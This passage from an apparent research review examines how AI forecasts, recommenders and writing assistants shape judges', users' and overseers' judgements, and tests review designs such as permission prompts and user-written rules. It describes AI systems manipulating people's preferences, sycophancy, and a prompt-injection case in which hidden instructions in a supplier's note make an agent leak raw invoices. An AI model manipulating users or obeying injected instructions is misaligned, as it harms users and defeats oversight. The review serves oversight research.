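After five years with a weight of 90%, courts are still handing down sentences of about 19 months, although no judge thinks that is right. A forecast that also used older rulings would change even more slowly. Anyone who consulted the database would find thousands of judges who seemed to agree on the longer sentence, when most of them had followed the forecast.

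The database also has gaps. China Judgments Online, the main public collection, holds more than 160 million documents, but courts don't publish every ruling, and Ferrari and colleagues note that nobody has fully accounted for what is missing. If the missing rulings are mostly controversial ones, the software will underestimate how often judges disagree.

### How judges respond

Most of the evidence comes from interviews, official statements and commentary. Luo quotes one provincial High Court describing a move from people watching people to algorithms watching people. Judges at a Jiangsu court told Luo that a platform that drafts judgments offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views. Luo also reports that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. These accounts show that the pressure exists in some courts, but the summary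 gives no figures on how common it is.

Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* (The Judge Under Observation), makes a similar argument from legal theory. Superiors once checked a judge's work mainly before or after a trial, but digital systems now let them follow every stage of the trial. Fan thinks this encourages judges to follow rules more closely but also produces superficial uniformity.

Other accounts suggest that the systems have less influence. In informal conversations reported in The Diplomat, judges complained that the "similar" cases were often not similar enough to help. Experienced judges didn't need the recommendations, while newer ones were willing to learn from them. In the long run, this learning could matter more than the warnings, because a judge who learned what is normal from the software will seldom disagree with it.

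Ferrari and colleagues also cite research on the 206 System, which Shanghai's courts use to check evidence and recommend sentences. Courts have mainly used it for simple, common types of case, and it hasn't fully delivered the promised benefits. In the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law interview *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, Benjamin Liebman, a specialist in Chinese law, says AI will be most useful in routine cases, which were already fairly standardised and so need it least. If so, the forecasts may cause little harm in most cases, but they won't much reduce the disparities that justified them.

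In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) found that judges in Shenzhen's courts first decide the case, then a language model drafts the reasons and the judges revise them. This order keeps the model from influencing the initial verdict, but it may weaken another safeguard. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that a conclusion doesn't hold up. They may miss the problem when a model writes the reasons, because it can produce plausible ones for almost any conclusion.

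The Shenzhen court says its AI system helped judges handle 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024. This claim doesn't show how much of the increase the AI caused or whether the rulings were any better.

None of these studies compares sentences before and after a court introduced warnings, or compares courts with and without them. It is therefore unclear whether the warnings have reduced the variation between judges that Wu measured. Research in the United States suggests that advice alone may achieve little. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that giving judges risk scores for sentencing neither improved public safety nor reduced imprisonment, partly because the judges often departed from the recommendations. The judges were also more likely to follow lenient recommendations for white defendants than for Black defendants.

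### AI drafts in the United States and a ban in France

Two American programmes give the decision-maker a draft instead of a warning. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that handles private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction cases argued entirely in writing. The system, trained partly on past awards, drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. In Los Angeles, a pilot reported by the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2026 uses AI to help judges write rulings in some cases.

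Neither arrangement centres on reporting disagreement to a superior, so the main burden of departing from the draft is rewriting it. But the draft can influence readers before they have formed a view, as the AI's verdicts influenced MIT Solve's screeners. A Chinese deviation warning is better in this respect because it arrives after the judge has drafted a ruling, though this advantage disappears if the same software has already recommended a sentence.

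Heavy caseloads help explain the appeal of such drafts. *Beyond chatbots* (Schwartz, 2026), a California judge's case for discussing these tools openly, describes a docket of about 930 civil cases with a third of one research attorney's time. A federal judge may have about 350 cases and several law clerks. Schwartz argues that courts should test any such tool for its particular task and that judges must never rubber-stamp its analysis. Early reports on California's pilots did not explain whether judges would evaluate the evidence independently or what safeguards would apply.

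Judges already rely on clerks' drafts, and courts generally don't disclose how. A shared model adds a new risk because it can repeat the same mistake in every courtroom that uses it, whereas different clerks make different mistakes. If developers later train the model on the resulting rulings, or on arbitration awards that began as its drafts, they could create the same loop as in China.

In France, by contrast, a 2019 law bans reusing judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling judges could expose them to pressure and help litigants choose a favourable court.

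The French ban makes it harder to build personal records like Faxin's and to show that a defendant's sentence depends on who hears the case. A study like Wu's would probably be illegal. But anyone can still use judgments without the judges' names to forecast the usual sentence. French judges could therefore still be influenced by a shared forecast, and researchers would find it difficult to tell which judges were following it.

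## Recommenders and writing assistants that change the preferences they predict

Deviation warnings in Chinese courts change what judges decide by discouraging departures from the usual sentence, but a judge who gives in may still think that sentence is wrong. A forecast can also change what someone thinks or wants. A recommender system, such as the software that fills a video feed, predicts what each user will choose and shows them more of it. A writing assistant predicts the next words of a sentence and offers them to the writer. Both show people the prediction before they act, and some people come to prefer what the system predicted.

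### Predictions that alter their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. They define two properties a model can have, where ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z:

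- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error on the data that it produces itself. It minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ), so the data change with every candidate model.
- A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data that θ* produces any better. It minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ*), so the data stay fixed while the candidates change.

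Retraining compares candidate models on the data that the last model produced, so if it settles anywhere, it settles at a stable model.

A version of the paper's example shows the difference. Suppose a video service forecasts whether viewers will watch a football clip. Without the forecast's influence, fans would watch 70% of the time and everyone else 30%. But the service promotes clips with high forecasts, so the true chance of watching rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below.

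The service forecasts that 70% of fans will watch, and 74% do. After retraining, it forecasts 74%, then 74.8% after the next round, and eventually settles at 75%, when 75% of fans watch. The model is now stable and its forecasts match what happens, but nothing in the new data shows that fans used to watch less.

The optimal model forecasts 83% for fans, but only 77% of them then watch. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because pushing viewers towards extremes makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to whether anyone is better off watching more football. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that an optimal model need not be the best fit to the data that results from deploying it. If the service retrained from 83%, its forecast would drift back to 75%.

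Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function has a suitable shape and the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that a stable model can be far from optimal.

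### How an accuracy check can hide drift

An even simpler model shows how a small bias can add up. Let x be a person's preference on some scale, such as how violent they like their films. The system forecasts x + b, where b is its bias, and recommends films to match. Watching them moves the person's preference a fraction a of the way towards the forecast, to x + ab.

If b = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the preference moves by 0.05 each round. If the system keeps the same bias when its developer retrains it, the next forecast starts from the new preference and is again 0.5 too high. After 20 rounds the preference has moved by 1.0, twice the bias of a single forecast.

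Now suppose the developer checks accuracy by comparing each forecast with what the person likes after watching. The forecast was x + 0.5 and the preference is now x + 0.05, so the measured error is 0.45 in every round, slightly less than the true bias of 0.5. The developer misses the drift because each comparison uses a preference that the forecast has just changed.

| Fraction of the way the person moves (a) | Error measured after exposure | Total drift after 20 rounds |
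|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 9.0 |

The more influence the system has, the more accurate it looks.

The model depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the bias survives retraining. It didn't in the football example, because the service corrected its forecasts until they matched what viewers did. A bias is more likely to survive if it comes from the system's goal, for example because the company earns more from some films than others. The second is that nothing reverses the person's drift. If each round also undid a tenth of the drift so far, the total would level off at 0.5.

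### Learning a machine's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people absorb a machine's bias. They used tasks with a right answer so that they could measure the bias. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad than happy, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

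The network seems to have exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. If a model can't predict people's answers from the faces, it is most accurate when it always predicts the more common answer. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every group as "more sad". A model of Claude Code users that always predicts "approve" is likewise predicting the more common answer.

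Another 50 people then did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 groups of faces, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers gradually became more biased, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant change, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because of who participants thought had given them. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, the figure for the last block was 55.3%.

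In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm's estimates were about 25 points too high, and working with it raised the average bias in people's own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with this algorithm alone, and for longer, and their bias averaged 5 points. But an algorithm that was always accurate reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By Glickman and Sharot's measure, the two algorithms influenced people equally, yet people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

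The third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced White men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. In each trial, participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a White man in 32% of trials before seeing the generated pictures and in 38% afterwards. The choices of a control group who saw abstract patterns instead didn't change significantly.

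Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so their experiments don't show whether the bias would have kept growing. They also don't know how long the effect lasts.

### Opinions suggested by a writing assistant

Unlike questions about faces and dots, most political questions have no right answer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to some of these writers that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

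Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the first group said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, the two assistants moved opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect for a task lasting a few minutes.

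Convenience explains only part of the effect. People who finished in under 160 seconds were the most affected, but those who took four to six minutes also leaned towards the view the assistant's suggestions supported. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Their posts leaned towards that view from the first sentence, so the suggestions don't seem to have persuaded them gradually. Jakesch and colleagues think some people may have inferred their opinion from what they found themselves writing.

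Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

The researchers needed two hidden instructions to keep the model biased. With only the first, the model tended to follow the writer's own view if the writer argued strongly for it, so they inserted a second before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary writing assistant, which only predicts what the writer will say, would probably have less effect. The study shows what a company could do with a slanted assistant, but doesn't measure how slanted commercial assistants are.

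Some of the same researchers ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, and published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), the suggestions in the first experiment favoured standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with them ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's view than people who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group, so new information doesn't fully explain the change.

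Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group in other ways.

The second experiment fixed a weakness of the 2023 study by recording people's opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, and fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its view, while the control group's did not.

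The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions would be biased, and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Similar warnings have worked against misinformation, and the team now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion to work. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

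Participants in a smaller study, *Reactive Writers* (2026), felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One disagreed with the assistant but still accepted a few suggestions, planning to delete them later. Several admitted that accepting suggestions had taken their text in directions they hadn't intended. *Reactive Writers* suggests that feeling in control may have made people more willing to accept suggestions. If so, giving overseers a reject button could make them less careful about what they accept.

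### What happens when people switch a feed on or off

Unlike these assistants, recommenders learn from each user for months or years. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites several studies in which feedback between recommenders and users made people's choices more alike and popular items more popular. But a recommender can change people's choices by showing them different things, without changing their preferences.

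The best evidence of a change in opinions comes from a 2023 field experiment on X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that nearly 5,000 users took part.

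Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this was because users kept following accounts they had found while it was on. The experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported, perhaps because political identities change more slowly than opinions on current issues.

This may help explain why researchers had earlier found no effect on political attitudes when they switched off the algorithm for users of Meta's platforms. The algorithm may never have influenced those attitudes, or it may have influenced them before the experiment began. In the drift model, removing the recommender after 20 rounds stops the drift but leaves the person 1.0 away from where they started. The platforms also differ, so Meta's algorithm may have had less effect.

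Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found a largely null result on YouTube. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they tested recommendations that keep showing people one side of an issue, and short exposure did little to polarise them. This is good evidence against the idea that a few one-sided videos can radicalise a typical viewer, but it doesn't rule out a small effect that builds up over years.

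A recommender can also treat a temporary change in behaviour as a lasting preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds, which unintentionally kept them more engaged after the campaign ended.

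None of these field experiments shows that a recommender changed people's preferences because doing so increased engagement. On X, engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but the change in opinions may not have caused the rise in engagement.

### Why changing the person can pay

Simulations can isolate that incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually adopt whichever preferences their feed is likely to satisfy. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement with the next item, with one that maximises total engagement over time. They scored the items each user chose against three sets of preferences: those the user had at that moment, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

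| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also rewarded for the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward ones that made their choices more predictable. The choices users ended up making had slightly negative value by their original preferences. Adding the other two scores to the system's goal prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

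Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that real settings may differ. They also tested whether a company could detect the problem from its logs by training a model of how users' preferences change. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's combined score as 8.91, when the true score was 6.33.

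Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain the incentive with an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. Showing him three gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gives 0. Any system that looks at least three steps ahead and values each theory by Bob's rating at the time will therefore convert him. It will do so even without a goal of manipulating anyone, because Bob's reactions are part of the environment it has learned to predict.

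One possible remedy is to choose more carefully whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for making that choice and find a serious problem with each. Six of the standards are below.

| Whose ratings count | Why it seems reasonable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | New preferences can't excuse what the system did | It may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
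| The person at each moment | Whoever lives through an experience should rate it | It rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | It ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the next step only | The system can't plan a long manipulation | It still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| The person they would have become without the system | It allows natural change | It gives no credit for improvements that only the system could bring |
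| Every person they could become, who must all prefer the system to its absence | No version of the person loses out | It may allow the system to do nothing at all |

Using initial preferences, which looks like the safest option, can go wrong in two ways. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Using initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that acted on his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

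Judging the system by Bob's final preferences gives it even more freedom. Even if it can act only once, it scores best by converting Bob, because only the converted Bob's rating counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that training language models on raters' verdicts resembles using this standard, since raters judge an answer after reading it. This rewards the model for winning raters over, including through sycophancy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites research in which flattering answers made users more trusting and dependent.

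Having a recommender look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It will keep using clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces users' trust later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this, but planning further ahead also makes converting Bob worthwhile.

### Which influence is legitimate?

One reply is that people never had uninfluenced preferences to protect. They get their tastes and opinions from parents, teachers, friends and advertisers, and they often choose to have their preferences changed, for example by taking a course in classical music or seeing a therapist. On this view, a recommender that introduces someone to jazz is doing what a friend might do.

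This is right about the baseline. Carroll and colleagues' simulation used a random feed to stand for natural change, but a random feed influences people too, and what they would otherwise have watched might have been worse for them. The influence also can't be judged good or bad from the mathematics alone. The 2024 paper points out that the same numbers in Bob's example could describe an influence most people would welcome. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, the system would seem to have been right to ignore the first complaint.

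But this doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. The piano teacher and the conspiracy feed differ mostly in how they change preferences. Neither approval beforehand nor approval afterwards can be the test of acceptable influence, because the child wouldn't approve beforehand and Bob does approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their preferences change, such as "help me to like exercise, but don't make me care less about my health". That would help adults who can foresee the change, though a system might influence these preferences too.

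Three further questions seem useful. Does the influence work by giving people reasons or evidence they can check? Would they still accept the new preference if they learned how they acquired it? Does whoever exerts the influence gain from the change even if the people influenced don't? A good piano teacher does well on the first two, because the child can hear the music improve and the parents can explain why they insisted.

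The slanted writing assistants do badly on the first question, since the same arguments had less effect when presented as a list. The second question remains open even for people who were warned about the bias. They still changed their opinions, but nobody reports asking whether they stood by the new ones. The accurate dot-counting algorithm does well on the first question because participants could, in principle, check it against the dots, and it improved their estimates. Recommenders are harder to assess because a feed may show someone good arguments they would never have found, even though the company selects those arguments by how long people spend reading them.

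### An overseer who learns from the system

Overseers are open to the same influence. Suppose a manager tolerates a risk of up to 5.0 on some scale, and a system that forecasts the manager's verdicts puts the limit at 5.5. With the same numbers as before, the manager's limit reaches 6.0 after 20 rounds. The manager would now approve an action with a risk of 5.8, which they would have refused at the start. The measured gap between the manager and the forecasts has been 0.45 throughout, so a record of their disagreements does not reveal the change.

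This is a problem for any design that relies on the overseer deciding before seeing the model's forecast. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the network's answer, yet their first answers still became more biased because they had learned the bias from earlier cases. Deciding first keeps the forecast for a case from influencing the verdict on that case, but earlier forecasts can still influence it.

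The influence of these systems on people's preferences also weakens Goldfarb's argument that machines will always need people to say what they want. Machines may still need that input, but it gives less protection than it seems to if the machine has helped to shape it.

An organisation could look for drift by having overseers judge some of their earliest cases again, or by comparing them with people who have never used the system. Either method could reveal a change, but not whether the change was for the worse. An overseer who has worked with an accurate system for a year may have improved, as the people who worked with the accurate algorithm did. Later events can help show which standard was better in fraud or bail cases, but not in prison sentencing or matters of editorial taste.

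The EU's AI Act tries to make overseers aware of automation bias. That awareness may not prevent such drift, since warnings didn't protect the people who used a slanted writing assistant.

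## Tests of designs that keep the human verdict decisive

Besides warning overseers about bias, an organisation can change the review procedure, for example by adjusting when overseers see the forecast, which facts come with it or how many cases they handle. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly one at a time and in small experiments.

### Deciding before seeing the forecast

The simplest change is to have reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs meant to make people think. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made recommendations, but in a quarter of cases it chose the wrong ingredient to remove. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its recommendation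 and an explanation immediately. In the other three, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the recommendation.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% in the designs that made them think. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary designs and 27% in the thinking designs. People without any AI picked it 49% of the time on the same meals, so even in the thinking designs, people did much worse with wrong advice than with none. The three thinking designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's advice works better than a simple delay.

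Over all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time in the ordinary designs and 57% in the others. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% in the ordinary designs and 67% in the others. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the other designs as reducing reliance on good advice as well as bad. If the same rates held for a more accurate AI that was wrong in less than about a fifth of cases, people would have picked the right ingredient more often in the ordinary designs.

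The evidence that people dislike deciding first is weaker than later summaries suggest. Participants rated the thinking designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But on average they wanted to use the thinking designs almost as much as the others (3.62 against 3.78), and the difference could be due to chance.

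Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a more realistic test in *Who Goes First?*, in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second.

Some of that agreement reflects what was visible on the X-ray. To isolate the AI's influence, Fogliato and colleagues relied on a red flag that appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, the flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report the finding if they saw it immediately and 11 points more likely if they had decided first.

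For findings on which radiologists usually agree, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Because the AI was usually right, deciding first did not improve results overall. Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who decided first and 91% for the others, but the groups were too small to establish a difference of that size.

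Those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Their verdicts were decisive, but they made little use of advice that was more accurate than their own answers.

Commitment to a first answer may explain this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether either answer was correct. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly found that AI summaries of customer reviews mattered most when people saw them first, and often changed nothing when people had already read the reviews.

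German breast cancer screening uses a version that seems to avoid this problem. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software that shows an alert only if a radiologist has judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI rates it highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the cancers found in this group.

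Several things may explain why these radiologists changed their minds much more often than the vets did. Alerts appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations and marked the suspicious area. Accepting an alert only sent the case to a meeting of several radiologists, so it didn't commit the radiologist to a diagnosis. The radiologists also seem to have looked again, since the typical examination with an alert took 99 seconds, compared with 30 for an ordinary one.

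Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for tests when the software was used. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, so the adjusted comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The software labelled 59% of examinations "normal" before anyone had read them. Radiologists did not judge those cases independently and typically spent 16 seconds on each, but they still found 20 cancers among them.

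The evidence is mixed on whether deciding first takes longer. The vets took about the same time either way, but a European guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, cites several chest-scan studies in which reading took longer and performance was slightly better when the software's results came second.

Requiring more effort from people doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. They went along with its suggestions 71.7% of the time without protection and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared next to the manipulative message. The warning had no detectable effect when they also had to write a reply to it. Warnings shown before the conversation had no clear effect either, which fits the writing-assistant researchers' suspicion that a warning must appear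 beside each suggestion. With only 30 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed smaller benefits.

### Better information at the prompt

A machine can also help without offering a verdict. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their choices were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system instead gave its advice as a descriptive flag, which left them to work out how to respond, their choices stayed unbiased.

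For coding agents and other AI agents, the question is which facts a permission prompt should include. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

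In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
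| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from adding facts. The final layout, which states for example that the attachment contains data from raw invoices, may have helped further. Its estimated effect was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The layout made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either layout.

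People took about twice as long with the fuller prompts and refused more harmless requests. These drawbacks matter more when violations are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 10,000 break the rules and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the final layout would stop about three more violations, but people would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and spend 47 more hours on review. Real reviewers would probably also become less careful if they almost never saw a violation.

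It would therefore make sense to use detailed prompts only for actions that an automatic check has flagged. Hossain and colleagues built such a check, which traces where the data in each file came from. In a separate test, it detected 89% of violations. Blocking whatever the check flagged or could not assess reduced the unsafe actions one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100.

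When a prompt states the consequence, reviewers may trust that statement without checking it. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one. The researchers link each statement to the events behind it so that reviewers can check it, and they say the next test should include deliberately wrong statements.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes also recording what would have led the agent to choose differently. For example, an agent might report that it kept the newer version of a file because the older one relied on a deleted component. A reviewer can check whether that is true, which isn't possible if the agent only says that it resolved the conflict. The paper illustrates the idea with Lumbroso's own projects but does not test it against ordinary explanations.

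### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge badly when asked to approve an action, they might do better by setting limits beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

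One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. The third group wrote rules before starting, choosing whether the agent could always act, must ask or must never act in each of four areas: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approving every action | Model review first | The user's own rules |
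|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap with model review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

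Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead ran automatically under the rules. People approved the other 133 at a prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. If they had approved 40% of the prompts, like the people who judged every action, the rules would have given about the same protection as case-by-case approval.

It isn't clear why they approved so many more, and Yan did not ask for their reasons. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that can't fully explain it, because more overreach went ahead in total. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the remaining requests were safe. Recruitment for this group also continued after the others had closed, though the result was similar among those recruited before then.

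Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. No task in the simulated day required private data, so "never" would have blocked all overreach into private data without interfering with any of them. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private data, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know what requests were coming, and a broad rule might have blocked something useful. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would cover and proposing narrower rules as they use the agent, such as always allowing messages to one particular person.

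### Asking fewer questions

Another way to help a reviewer is to send them fewer cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard that scores each action for risk, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. The person's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is their capacity. They catch everything until they reach C. Each further review lowers the chance by 2 points, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore reaches the minimum after 65 reviews.

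Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to include many hard cases.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond a certain point, asking the reviewer about more actions makes the system less safe, but that point is well past the reviewer's capacity. Even for a reviewer with a capacity of 10, it is 64% of 125 actions, or 80 reviews. It is this high because a tired reviewer still catches some dangerous actions, whereas an action that the guard wrongly allows always goes ahead.

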